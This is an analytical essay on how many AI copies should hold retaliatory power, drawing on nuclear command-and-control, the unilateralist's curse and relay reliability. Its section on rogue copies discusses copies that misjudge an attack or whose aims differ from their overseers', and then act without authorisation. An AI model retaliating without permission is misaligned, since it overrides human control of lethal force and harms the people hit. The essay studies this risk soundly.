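# How redundancy trades reliable retaliation against the chance of one rogue AI copy

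## Why would an AI system give several copies the power to retaliate?

Deterrence by retaliation relies on the threat that an attacker will suffer afterwards. The threat is empty if the attacker can first destroy whatever would carry it out. States with nuclear weapons have dealt with this problem largely through redundancy, by keeping more forces, and sometimes more people with the authority to use them, than a single retaliation would need. An advanced AI system that relied on a threat of retaliation could do the same by running several copies of itself, where each copy is a running instance that can carry out the retaliation on its own. Each extra copy makes it more likely that at least one survives an attack, but also that at least one acts without permission.

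The fleet of retaliating copies is hypothetical, and the numbers used for it are illustrations, not estimates. A government that deployed the system might give the copies permission to retaliate, or the system might do so itself through a rule for its copies, but the arithmetic is the same either way. Most of the vocabulary comes from the Cold War, when American strategists worked on the same problem with bombers and generals.

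### Second strike and decapitation

A second strike is retaliation by forces that have survived an opponent's first attack. The best-known statement of the idea is *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958), an essay published by RAND, an American policy research organization. To deter an attack, Wohlstetter wrote, means "being able to strike back in spite of it". Deterrence therefore depends much more on how many weapons would still work after an attack than on how many there were before it. Wohlstetter was arguing against the common belief that two nuclear-armed states deter each other automatically. The commentator Richard Rovere had claimed that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would be enough to hold off an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombs would probably never arrive. Even if the bombers were kept at ten separate points, in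 shelters that could withstand anything short of the bomb crater itself, he put the chance of one surviving the attack directed at it at around one in a million.

Survival is only one of six hurdles on Wohlstetter's list. A retaliatory force must first run stably in peacetime, within its budget and without too many false alarms and accidents. It must then survive the attack, make and communicate the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences and destroy the target. The decision is an obvious weak point, because an attacker can prevent retaliation without destroying every bomber if it kills the people who give the order or cuts the lines that carry it. Strategists call this kind of attack decapitation.

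The Defense Post (2024) summarizes Wohlstetter's worry that the more exposed the American deterrent was to a surprise attack, the more tempted an enemy would be to gamble in a crisis. The same worry applies if a single AI copy holds all the power to retaliate. An opponent that fears the copy, and thinks one well-prepared attack would disable it, has a reason to attack that it would not have if the copy were harmless. If the attack succeeds, the opponent has no punishment to fear.

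This weakness also puts pressure on the side that owns the deterrent. Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, describes a persistent Cold War worry that American commanders in an extreme crisis might advise the president to launch during a Soviet attack, or even before it began, because nobody could be certain that the command system would still work afterwards. Davis adds that the most credible assessments of the mid-1980s predicted that retaliation would get through. Fear that the command system would fail could therefore push leaders to act hastily even when failure was unlikely.

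Davis describes two ways to keep an authorized decision possible after an attack. A state can make sure that its leadership survives, or it can hand out the authority beforehand, which the literature calls pre-delegation. President Eisenhower pre-delegated authority in 1957, when his instructions allowed the armed forces to use nuclear weapons in specified circumstances if there was no time to get a decision from the president. Feaver and Geers report in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that up to seven senior commanders held launch authority at some point between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. In their account, the main benefit of pre-delegation is that it reliably gets around decapitation. It is also close to free, whereas communications that could withstand every conceivable attack would be prohibitively expensive. Giving several AI copies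 the power to retaliate is another form of pre-delegation and has the same appeal.

### The always/never dilemma

Sharing the power to retaliate has a cost, which the political scientist Peter Feaver's phrase "the always/never dilemma" describes. Leaders want a weapon always to work when they properly order its use, and never to work otherwise. Arceneaux (2019), reviewing work by Feaver and another political scientist, Scott Sagan, explains in *Beyond the Rubicon* that measures for one goal tend to harm the other. For example, a lock that opens only with a code from the capital will stop a rogue officer, but it will also stop a loyal one from retaliating after the capital has been destroyed.

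Sagan thought the two demands could not both be met in full. He wrote in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that political authorities had asked the American nuclear commands "to do the impossible" (transcribed in Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*). The commands had to be able to strike at any time, even after a catastrophic attack, without ever having a serious accident or an unauthorized use. He attributed the problems he found to limits on how safe any organization can be, rather than to incompetent organizations.

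It is tempting to read the dilemma as a contest between deterrence and safety, with "always" serving the one and "never" the other. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, gives a reason to think that this is too simple. A state cannot credibly threaten with weapons that may fail when it needs them. But if the weapons might go off although nobody has crossed a red line, the target has little reason to respect the line. A deterrent threat contains an assurance as well as a warning: stay on your side and nothing will happen to you. Say that an opponent expects punishment with probability 0.9 if it crosses the line and 0.8 if it does not. Restraint then buys it a difference of only 0.1, however terrible the punishment is. Unauthorized acts therefore do their damage twice, once directly and once by making obedience less worthwhile. (When the chance of such an act is very small,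 the second effect is small too.)

Lindsay finds both mistakes in the film *Dr. Strangelove*. The Soviets build a doomsday machine that retaliates automatically against any attack, and the Americans leave too much authority to an unbalanced wing commander. Together, these mistakes destroy the world, though neither government wanted that.

Feaver and Sagan distinguished assertive control, which keeps nuclear weapons under central political authority, from delegative control, which gives lower commanders the ability to use them. Arceneaux objects that every nuclear state must delegate at some point to be able to use its weapons, so it is more useful to ask when. Some states delegate in peacetime, some early in a crisis and some only late in one. In an essay on strategic stability, Arceneaux argues that delegating early in a crisis risks unintended nuclear escalation. The AI fleet considered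 here is at the permissive end of this scale. Its copies hold the power to retaliate in peacetime as well as in a crisis, so the chance of an unauthorized act accumulates over the whole period.

### From commanders to copies

The nuclear literature is about people and machinery, so applying it to software means reasoning by analogy. Three features seem to transfer well: an operator can multiply copies, spread them over data centres in different countries, and lose contact with them. Loss of contact matters most, because a copy that must wait for a signal is useless after decapitation. Each copy therefore has to hold everything it needs to act alone. Feaver and Geers conclude that a human commander equipped to give a legitimate launch order without the president must also be able to make an illegitimate order look genuine to everyone further down the chain. An AI copy equipped to retaliate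 alone after an attack is likewise dangerous before one, because it could act without authorisation.

Other parts of the comparison with submarines don't fit AI well. Copies of one AI system share weights, the numerical values fixed in training that largely determine how the system behaves, so two copies given the same misleading input may well make the same mistake at the same time. Two officers in different submarines are less likely to do so because they have had different lives. Lindsay's nearest equivalent is the "technical monoculture", a set of identical systems that an attacker can target more easily than a mixed one. He recommends both redundancy and variety as defences, but identical copies add only redundancy, and he admits that variety makes the engineering much harder.

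Copies are also cheap. Wohlstetter held that dispersing bombers was worth the expense only up to a point, because every new base cost money to build and run. An AI copy needs hardware and electricity, but nobody has to train it again. Budgets did much to limit the number of nuclear weapons and launch sites. They limit the number of copies far less, so the main remaining reason to stop adding copies is the risk that the copies themselves bring.

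The case for giving several copies this power also depends on the weapon. Feaver and Geers wrote in 2017 that the always/never dilemma would apply somewhat differently to cyber operations than to nuclear ones. They argued that cyber attacks did not threaten a society's existence, so leaders had less reason to accept the risks of pre-delegation. Cyber attacks were also harder to attribute, because malicious code, unlike a ballistic missile, often does not reveal where it came from. If copies retaliated by cyber means, a single unauthorized act might do less harm than a nuclear launch, but a copy could more easily hit the wrong party.

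No government has disclosed a nuclear command system in which an AI can order retaliation by itself. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects statements in favour of human control over nuclear use from the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, but none from Israel or North Korea. The states have not agreed on what human control means. Under the American definition, a human "in the loop" must select and authorize the target, while a human "on the loop" can only step in to stop a machine that would otherwise proceed. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls the principle of human control necessary but insufficient, and says the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are still racing to bring AI tools into nuclear command.

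In November 2026 the principle gained some wider support. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports the American treasury secretary's account of an understanding between the two presidents that no major military operation should start without a human involved. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or who would monitor it. These are all declarations of policy, and outsiders cannot easily check whether the actual systems follow them. Most of the declarations concern only nuclear weapons, and none settles whether retaliation in cyberspace can be automated. Feaver and Geers expected the very short time to respond there to make some automation inevitable, at least for defending networks.

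The closest precedent is the Soviet system known as Perimeter or Dead Hand. According to War on the Rocks, an online defence publication, it monitored for a nuclear attack and, if it could not reach the Soviet leadership, passed launch authority to a lower-level official. In the hypothetical fleet, several copies of a program replace that human official.

### Three routes to an unauthorized act

An unauthorized act is any use of the retaliatory power without valid permission. A copy that commits one is called rogue here, even if it meant well.

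The simplest way for a copy to go rogue is to malfunction. A bug, a damaged component or an intruder's tampering makes it do something that no one intended. Lindsay notes that nuclear safety experts have compiled a long list of close calls that began with computer glitches, loose parts and faults in early-warning radar, and that a saboteur can learn from such faults what to attack.

In an honest misjudgment, a copy that may be working as designed wrongly concludes that an attack has happened. Isolation makes this error hard to avoid, because decapitation and a severed cable would both look like a dead communications link from inside a data centre. An enemy or a prankster can exploit the confusion. Lindsay describes the mad general in *Dr. Strangelove* as essentially a hacker, since he deceived loyal airmen into attacking.

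The last route is differing aims, where a copy understands the situation and knows that it lacks permission but acts anyway. General Curtis LeMay, who led the American bomber force, came close to announcing that he would do this when he told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack he would destroy them on the ground. Feaver and Geers describe a more ordinary version of the problem, in which officers may feel that they must use their weapons or lose them, while civilians might accept some military losses to keep a war from growing. Shared weights might reduce the differences among AI copies, though long separation under different instructions could widen them again. Shared weights offer no protection if all the copies have the same aims but those aims differ from those of whoever set the rules.

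A measure against one route may not block the others. Better sensors, for example, reduce misjudgment but don't help with a copy that sees the situation accurately and disagrees about what to do.

### The quantities

Five quantities are enough to state the trade-off. The values in the last column are the running example, worked out for a single copy.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | With one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
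| N | Fleet size | Number of copies that hold the power to retaliate | 1 |
| s | Survival probability | Chance that a given copy survives an attack and then retaliates as intended | 0.3 |
| r | Rogue probability | Chance that a given copy commits an unauthorized act in one year | 0.001 |
| R | Retaliation probability | Chance that at least one copy retaliates after an attack | 0.3 |
| U | Fleet rogue probability | Chance that at least one copy commits an unauthorized act in one year | 0.001 |

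The survival probability s is the chance that a copy clears every hurdle on Wohlstetter's list after the peacetime one, so a copy that survives the attack but cannot reach its target counts as a failure. The peacetime hurdle, which includes accidents and false alarms, counts toward r instead. So do differing aims, which are not on Wohlstetter's list.

With s at 0.3, a lone copy would leave seven attacks in ten unanswered, which makes it a poor deterrent. With r at 0.001, it would commit an unauthorized act in about one year out of a thousand, and whether that is tolerable depends on what the act destroys. The two results are not directly comparable, because R matters only if somebody attacks, whereas U is a risk every year. Adding copies raises both, but at different rates. If the copies fail independently, R climbs steeply and then levels off, while U keeps rising in almost a straight line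 long after that.

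## How fast do the two probabilities grow if copies fail independently?

The way to find both probabilities is to work out the chance that nothing happens and subtract it from one. A copy with survival probability s fails to retaliate with probability 1 − s, which is 0.7 in the running example. Two copies both fail with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, three with probability 0.343, and N copies with probability (1 − s)^N. In every other case at least one copy retaliates, so:

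R = 1 − (1 − s)^N

The chance of a rogue act follows in the same way. A copy gets through a year without an unauthorized act with probability 1 − r, or 0.999. All N copies do so with probability (1 − r)^N, which gives:

U = 1 − (1 − r)^N

Multiplying the probabilities like this is correct only if the copies fail independently, meaning one copy's failure doesn't change the chance that another fails. Copies that share weights or a power supply can easily violate that assumption.

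| Copies (N) | At least one retaliates (R) | None retaliates (1 − R) | At least one goes rogue in a year (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 83% | 17% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 97% | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 0.08% | 2.0% |
| 50 | almost 100% | about 1 in 56 million | 4.9% |
| 100 | almost 100% | negligible | 9.5% |

### Why one curve flattens and the other doesn't

An extra copy helps only if all the others have failed. The second copy adds 21 percentage points to R, because the first fails 70% of the time and the second then works 30% of the time. The tenth adds 1.2 points and the twentieth about 0.03, because at least one of the other copies almost always works.

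The same rule holds for U. An extra copy adds to the risk only in years when none of the others goes rogue. For the twentieth copy, that is 98 years in 100, so it adds almost its full 0.1 percentage points. As long as N × r is well below one, U is roughly N × r, so doubling the number of copies roughly doubles the risk.

U does flatten eventually, because its formula describes the same curve as R's at a different scale. R passes 50% at the second copy, and U only at about the 693rd. In any fleet of moderate size, R has therefore flattened while U is still rising steeply.

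A designer also needs to know r more accurately than s, because redundancy compensates for errors in s but not in r. With 20 copies, if s is really 0.2 and not 0.3, R drops only from 99.9% to 98.8%. If r is really 0.002 and not 0.001, U nearly doubles, from 2.0% to 3.9%. But r is hard to measure. To be 95% confident that it is no higher than 0.001, a tester would need about 3,000 copy-years without an incident, under conditions like those of real service.

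### Exposure over time

Unlike R, U builds up over the years. If r stays constant and each year is independent of the last, the chance of at least one unauthorized act in T years is 1 − (1 − r)^(N × T). For twenty copies, that chance is about 18% over ten years and 63% over fifty.

Copies and years are interchangeable in this formula, so 20 copies kept for ten years carry the same risk as 200 copies kept for one. A deterrent usually has to last as long as the threat does, so an annual risk of 2% that may look acceptable when someone approves the fleet adds up over the years. The operator could reduce r over time by finding and fixing faults, but r could also rise, for instance if isolated copies drift apart or their hardware ages.

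### Honest misjudgment and the unilateralist's curse

So far r has covered malfunction, honest misjudgment and differing aims together. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why giving every copy good intentions and no bias towards acting is not enough to eliminate honest misjudgment.

In their model, each of N agents can launch some initiative alone. The initiative has a true value V*, which is negative if everyone would be better off without it. No agent knows V*. Each sees V* plus a random error of its own, and acts if the total is positive. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x, a single agent wrongly launches a harmful initiative with probability p = 1 − F(−V*). The probability that at least one of them does so is:

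P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

This is the formula for U with p in place of r. The only difference is that p applies to one occasion and r applies to one year, so they are equal if a copy faces one ambiguous event a year and can go wrong in no other way. In the fleet, the initiative is retaliation, and V* is negative whenever nobody has attacked.

Bostrom and his co-authors give an example in which an initiative's true value is −1 and each agent's estimate of that value has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent wrongly judges the initiative worthwhile about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent acts is about 50% with four agents and 58% with five, and the same formula gives 97% for twenty.

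All the agents in the model want what is best for everyone, and their errors are as likely to be too low as too high. But the most optimistic agent decides for the whole group. With twenty independent estimates, the average will usually be within about 0.2 of the truth, but the highest will on average be almost 1.9 above it. As the group grows, the highest estimate tends to get less accurate even though the average improves. Bostrom and colleagues compare this problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and overpay. They also call it the obverse of Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result on why larger groups with independent errors tend to judge better.

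Their clearest historical example is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. Austin expected little harm, but the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

The same mechanism makes redundancy work. If the true value is +1 instead of −1, five agents who each follow their own estimate will almost never all hold back. Letting any copy act therefore makes a fleet more likely to respond both to real attacks and to false alarms.

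### How people behave when any one of them can act

Human subjects tend to fall for the curse, though less consistently than the simple model suggests. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary ones with another 847. Some experiments presented scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, or lawyers and judges, while others had laypeople play games. In every experiment, the people who could impose an event on the group shared a goal but had different information about whether the event would serve it.

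People often imposed an event that, on their own information, looked only slightly better than the alternative, even when others might have known more. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, and this sometimes stopped them from imposing an event that looked desirable. The first tendency was usually stronger, so they imposed too often. The fear of responsibility reduced the excess when only a few people could impose and they knew that the stakes were high.

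Baldava's *Unilateralist*, a 2025 computer simulation, reconstructs the game in the fifth experiment. A prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B. The group opens A unless at least one player insists on B. Each player gets a private hint that points to one of the boxes and has a stated chance, from 51% to 100%, of being right. Each player decides in advance how strong a hint must be before they insist on B.

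In Baldava's fit to the published data, players set this bar at about 76 on average when the prize was one cent, and about four points higher when it was a dollar. The number of players made almost no difference: going from three players to a hundred raised the bar by about two points. The bar that would serve the group best climbs from about 75 with three players to 94 with twenty and 98 with a hundred. A trio playing for a cent therefore gets it about right, perhaps by luck. Twenty players who all kept their bar at 76 would wrongly open B in roughly 70% of the rounds in which the prize was in A. With a bar of 94 they would do so in about 8%, and would still open B in more than nine-tenths of the rounds when they should. (These are an outside modeller's approximations, so the pattern deserves more trust than the exact figures.)

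In *Failures of Contingent Thinking and the Winner's Curse*, Louis (2025) used an experiment on the auction version of the problem to separate two mistakes that could explain why people don't adjust. One is not thinking through the situation in which their choice would matter. The other is failing to see that other players' actions reflect what those players know. Many participants made only the first mistake, and a similar fraction made the second.

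Neither study tested AI systems. A copy trained on human writing might inherit the habit of ignoring how many others could act, but not the fear of responsibility that partly offsets it.

### The reply: copies that know N can ask for stronger evidence

The curse depends on each agent acting on its own estimate as though nobody else could act. The theory of juries gives an agent that knows the size of the group a reason not to do this.

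Suppose a jury must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote then changes the verdict only if all the other jurors have voted to convict, so a rational juror should ask what to believe in that case. If the other votes reflect honest impressions, they are strong evidence of guilt, perhaps strong enough to outweigh the juror's own doubts. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) models jurors who reason this way and shows that requiring unanimity can produce many wrongful convictions and many wrongful acquittals. The chance of convicting an innocent person can rise with the size of the jury.

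The fleet retaliates if even one copy decides to, so a copy's decision changes the outcome only when all the others hold back. A copy that thinks it has seen an attack should therefore estimate how likely it is that the attack is real, assuming no other copy responds. It can do this without observing the others.

In the running example, each other copy fails to retaliate after a real attack with probability 0.7, mostly because the attack has destroyed it or cut it off. Suppose that each stays silent with probability 0.999 if there was no attack. The silence of one other copy then multiplies the odds of a real attack by about 0.7, and the silence of nineteen divides them by about 860. Each vote would be more informative in a jury whose members all survive to vote, but a factor of 860 is more than enough to outweigh a marginal sensor reading.

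A copy should still act sometimes. If every copy always stayed silent, their silence would carry no information, and a copy with good evidence should then act. The stable policy lies between never acting and always acting on the evidence. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, an online post, calculates this policy for agents who each receive only a yes-or-no hint. It assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad, prior odds are even, and hints are right 75% of the time. Under these assumptions, fifteen agents should each act on a "yes" only about 15% of the time. They would then launch a harmful initiative in about 43% of cases, which is much better than the 99% if they all trusted their hints but still far too high for anything dangerous.

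Much of the remaining error comes from how crude the evidence is. *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries* (Duggan and Martinelli, 1998) lets jurors receive evidence of any strength. The jurors then vote to convict when the evidence exceeds a cut-off, instead of randomizing. Similarly, each copy in the fleet would retaliate only if its evidence exceeded a cut-off, which the copies need to raise as their number grows.

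Bostrom and colleagues calculated such a bar for their own model, in which an initiative's true value is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A lone agent should act on any positive estimate. Two agents should each wait for an estimate of at least 0.54, and four for an estimate of at least 1. With four agents, an initiative worth −1 then goes ahead about 9% of the time, compared with half the time if each agent acted on any positive estimate. The higher bar also reduces the chance that an initiative worth +1 goes ahead, from almost 100% to 94%.

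They doubted that people could use this method, because people have different prior beliefs and limited ability to calculate, and because real outcomes can rarely be reduced to one number. The first two problems seem less serious for copies of one AI system, which could start from the same prior beliefs and compute the bar in advance. The third applies equally to the copies.

Armstrong (2012) shows in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse* that if identical agents all follow the best strategy they can share, none can improve the expected outcome by deviating alone. The agents are assumed to have the same preferences, to be equally likely to see any piece of evidence and to be unable to communicate. These assumptions suit copies unusually well. Expected value changes in direct proportion to any one agent's change of strategy, and because the agents are identical,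 a small change by one of N agents has the same effect as a change 1/N as large by all of them. An individual change therefore can't help unless a shared change would. This means that a copy that accepts its builders' goals has no reason to lower its own threshold for acting. Armstrong notes that agents might do better with different roles. For example, making one copy the sole decider would remove the curse, but it would also bring back the single target that the fleet was supposed to eliminate.

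Some evidence suggests that people can reason about the decisive case. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), groups of three or six people did a jury-like task in which conviction required either a majority or a unanimous vote. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. But the theory also predicts more wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, and the groups produced fewer, so it is an unreliable guide to what a whole group will do.

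### How much caution costs

Suppose each copy summarizes its evidence of an attack as a single number. In peacetime, this number follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A lone copy that accepts a false-alarm chance of 0.001 should set its threshold at 3.09 standard deviations above the mean.

With 20 copies at the same bar, the chance that at least one raises a false alarm is about 2%. To bring that back down to 0.1%, each copy's chance of a false alarm must fall to about 0.005%, or one in 20,000, which requires a bar of 3.89. If a real attack raises the mean signal to 5, the higher bar reduces each copy's chance of detecting it from about 97% to 87%.

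Each copy becomes a little less reliable, but the fleet's reliability barely changes. If the original s of 0.3 included a 97% chance of detection, it drops to about 0.27, and R for 20 copies goes from 99.92% to 99.80%. Raising the bar further, to 4.5, would still leave R at about 99%, and the fleet's false-alarm chance would be less than a tenth of the original lone copy's. Under these assumptions, twenty cautious copies are both safer and more reliable than one ordinary copy, which is a strong counterargument to the curse.

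But this result relies heavily on the noise being normal. A normal distribution has thin tails, meaning that extreme errors are very rare, so a small rise in the bar eliminates nearly all of them. A Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation has tails that fall off more slowly. With Laplace noise, a lone copy would need a bar of 4.39 and each of 20 copies would need a bar of 6.51. With the same mean signal of 5, detection would fall from 79% to 6%. If s was 0.3 at the lower bar, R for the fleet would fall to about 36%.

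It would be hard to tell which case applied, because the two distributions look broadly similar near the middle, where almost all the data would be, while the bar depends on errors that occur once in 20,000 readings. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, similarly argues that extreme events leave little data, so estimates of them depend on the choice of model and different actors reach very different conclusions. He thinks this makes the curse worse for such events, whereas institutions such as drug trials and international negotiations already keep it in check in much of ordinary life. He names future AI as a case that combines this problem with new technology and weak regulation.

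A higher bar for evidence also reduces only the risk from honest misjudgment. A copy with a corrupted trigger never applies the bar, and one with different aims can ignore it. If those two causes accounted for half of the running example's rogue probability, 20 copies would still have a 1.0% chance of an unauthorized act each year, no matter how much evidence they demanded.

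## How many copies are best against a fixed threat?

The best number of copies is unlimited if only retaliation matters and zero if only preventing unauthorized acts matters. To choose a number in between, a designer has to decide how bad a failure to retaliate is relative to an unauthorized act.

Let A be the yearly loss from having no copy able to retaliate, and B the loss from an unauthorized act. A already includes the chance of attack: if an attack has a 1% chance of coming this year and the lack of retaliation would then cost 500 units, A is 5. B includes no such chance, because U supplies it. The threat is fixed in the sense that an attack is equally likely whatever the size of the fleet, so deterrence plays no part yet. The expected loss in a year is then:

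L(N) = A(1 − s)^N + B[1 − (1 − r)^N]

The first term is A times the chance that no copy retaliates, and the second is B times U. The loss is A with no copies and approaches B as the number of copies grows, because at least one copy becomes almost certain to go rogue.

### When to stop adding copies

Suppose the fleet has N copies and the designer considers one more. Since the newcomer matters only when none of the others acts, it saves As(1 − s)^N on average by retaliating and costs Br(1 − r)^N by going rogue. The extra copy is worth having as long as the saving exceeds the cost:

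As(1 − s)^N > Br(1 − r)^N

Collecting the powers of N on one side and taking logarithms gives the rule. Keep adding copies while

N < ln(As/Br) / ln((1 − r)/(1 − s))

In the running example each added copy shrinks the next one's saving by 30% but its cost by only 0.1%. Once the cost is larger it stays larger, so no better fleet size can lie further on. (The rule needs s to be larger than r.)

When A equals B, the right-hand side is ln 300 divided by ln(0.999/0.7), or about 16.04. Since 16 is below that, a fleet of 16 should add a seventeenth copy and then stop. The seventeenth copy helps only slightly, because it reduces the expected loss by 0.000997 of A but increases it by 0.000984 of B.

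The rule also covers when it is best to have no fleet. A first copy reduces losses by As but adds a loss of Br, so if As is no larger than Br, even one copy isn't worth having. In the running example, this happens when A is at most 1/300 of B.

| Case | Limit from the rule | Best N | R | U | Expected loss, as a share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, A = B | 16.04 | 17 | 99.8% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
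| A = B/10 | 9.56 | 10 | 97.2% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| A = B/100 | 3.09 | 4 | 76.0% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| A = B/300 | 0 | none | 0% | 0% | 0.3% |
| A = B, r = 0.0001 | 22.45 | 23 | 99.97% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| A = B, r = 0.01 | 9.81 | 10 | 97.2% | 9.6% | 12.4% |
| A = B, s = 0.1 | 44.13 | 45 | 99.1% | 4.4% | 5.3% |
| A = B, s = 0.6 | 6.99 | 7 | 99.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |

Equal weights simplify the algebra, but if an unanswered attack and an unauthorized act did the same harm, A would equal B only if an attack were certain every year. With a 1% yearly chance of attack, A would be a hundredth of B, and the best fleet would have four copies instead of seventeen. If attacks came once in 300 years or less often, the best fleet would have none. Seventeen copies would be best against a 1% threat only if an unanswered attack were about a hundred times as bad as an unauthorized act.

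### What moves the answer

The rule depends on A and B only through the logarithm of their ratio, so large disagreements about them lead to modest disagreements about N. Doubling A relative to B adds about two copies, and multiplying it by ten adds six or seven. When N is small, however, a difference of two copies can be the difference between having a fleet and having none.

The rogue probability, r, is also inside that logarithm. With A equal to B, a tenfold fall in r raises the best size only from 17 copies to 23, but it cuts the loss from 1.9% of B to about 0.26%. Most of that reduction would occur even if the fleet stayed at 17 copies, where the loss would be 0.40%. Making each copy safer therefore reduces the loss much more than getting the number of copies exactly right.

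Survival probability s affects the best fleet size more than r does. At s = 0.6 seven copies are enough, while at s = 0.1 the best number is 45, because each extra copy then removes only a tenth of the remaining chance that no copy retaliates. A designer who believed s was 0.3 and built 17 copies would have an expected loss of 18.4% of B if s was really 0.1, against 5.3% with 45 copies. Choosing the wrong size because r was underestimated tenfold adds less to the expected loss, since 17 copies at r = 0.01 give 15.9%, against 12.4% with the best fleet of ten. Designers therefore need a good estimate of s mainly to choose the fleet's size, and a good estimate of r mainly to know how dangerous the fleet is.

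The choice of a year as the unit of time hardly matters. Over a decade, A grows tenfold and the chance that a given copy goes rogue grows almost tenfold, so the ratio As/Br stays nearly the same and the best size is still 17.

### How much a wrong number costs

The loss changes slowly near its minimum. When A equals B, the loss with 16 copies is less than 0.1% higher than with 17, and any fleet of 14 to 20 copies comes within 8% of the lowest possible loss. Seven copies too many raise the loss by about a quarter, but seven too few double it. This is because the chance that nobody retaliates grows by more than 40% with each copy removed, while the rogue risk falls almost linearly.

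Fleets with nearly the same expected loss can carry different risks. Fourteen copies leave an attack unanswered 0.7% of the time and commit an unauthorized act in 1.4% of years, compared with 0.08% and 2.0% for twenty copies. A designer who suspects that B is too low, or who would rather fail to answer a disaster than cause one, can choose the smaller fleet and cut the yearly rogue risk by 30% with little change in expected loss. Small changes can still matter when the stakes are high. Moving from 17 copies to 20 adds about 0.0014 of B to the expected loss each year, which would be 1,400 expected deaths if B stood for a million deaths.

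### The same problem in electrical relays

Engineers worked out this mathematics for relays, which are switches that an electric current opens or closes. A relay can fail to conduct when it should (fail open) or conduct when it shouldn't (fail closed). Moore and Shannon (1956), in *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays*, showed that enough relays in the right arrangement make a circuit as reliable as desired, however poor the individual relays are. They replaced a single relay with a network of identical ones, as Drăgoi, Cowell and colleagues explain in *How Reliable are Compositions of Series and Parallel Networks Compared with Hammocks?* By Drăgoi and colleagues' account, this needed a hundred to a thousand times less redundancy than the mathematician John von Neumann's earlier proposal to copy whole logic gates and combine their outputs, partly by voting.

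The fleet corresponds to relays wired in parallel, where current flows if any one of them closes. A copy that fails to retaliate, with probability 1 − s, corresponds to a relay that fails open, and a copy that acts unprompted, with probability r, corresponds to one that fails closed. The circuit can't turn on if every relay fails open, but a single relay that fails closed keeps it on permanently.

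*System Reliability Concepts*, a chapter of Hoang Pham's textbook *System Software Reliability*, gives the reliability of such a circuit as the chance that no relay fails closed minus the chance that all of them fail open. In the fleet's terms:

Reliability = (1 − r)^N − (1 − s)^N

This reliability equals R − U. When A equals B, the expected loss is A × (1 − reliability), so the fleet with the lowest loss is also the most reliable circuit. Pham's formula for the best number of parallel components gives 16.04, which is rounded up to 17.

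Pham notes that when components can fail in two ways, redundancy can lower a system's reliability as well as raise it. The best number of components is one if they fail closed more often than open, and two for most other practical failure rates. For instance, relays that fail open 5% of the time and closed 1% of the time work best in pairs. The fleet needs so many more copies because each one fails to retaliate 70% of the time, a far higher failure rate than engineers would accept in a relay.

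Gell, Okuno and Shinofuji (1976) credit Barlow, Hunter and Proschan with determining the best number of redundant units under two types of failure. Later work generalized the question to circuits that close when at least k of their n components close, and the fleet is the case k = 1. *Optimal system size for k-out-of-n systems with competing failure modes* (1991) finds the n that makes the system most reliable, and *Optimal designs of (k,n-k+1)-out-of-n:F systems* (1991) allows one system failure to be worse than the other, as with A and B. Assaf, Ben-Dov and Krieger (1986), in *Optimal Design of Systems Subject to Two Types of Error*, treated relay circuits and juries as the same problem, with votes in place of relays.

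*An Explicit Closed-Form Formula for Profit-Maximizing k-out-of-n Systems* (Sah, 1990) has the model closest to the fleet. Its system faces one of two situations, each with a known probability. In one the components should close, and in the other they should open. A copy's two failures also belong to different occasions, one before an attack and one after it, whereas a textbook relay is either good, stuck open or stuck closed. Sah combines the costs of the two errors and the probabilities of the two situations into one ratio, which corresponds to B/A here. If the costs are equal and the situations equally likely, the problem reduces to the ordinary reliability case, which Sah credits to Ben-Dov (1980). Sah finds the best k for a fixed n, while the fleet problem has k fixed at one and varies n.

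Sah's main formula assumes that a component is more likely to close when it should than when it shouldn't, which for a copy means that s is larger than r. If s is not larger than r, Sah finds that only the extreme values of k can be best. The same holds for the number of copies, so it is best to have none if A is smaller than B and as many as possible if A is larger.

In Pham's equal-cost setting, the best number of components rises as open failures become more common. When costs are unequal, a more dangerous attacker likewise calls for a larger fleet, but only until the copies are too fragile to be worth their risk. If A is a tenth of B, the best size is 10 at s = 0.3, 23 at s = 0.1 and 37 at s = 0.02, then drops to zero at s = 0.01. Just before that drop, the best fleet is large but does little good. With 37 copies at s = 0.02, the loss is still 84% of what it would be with no fleet.

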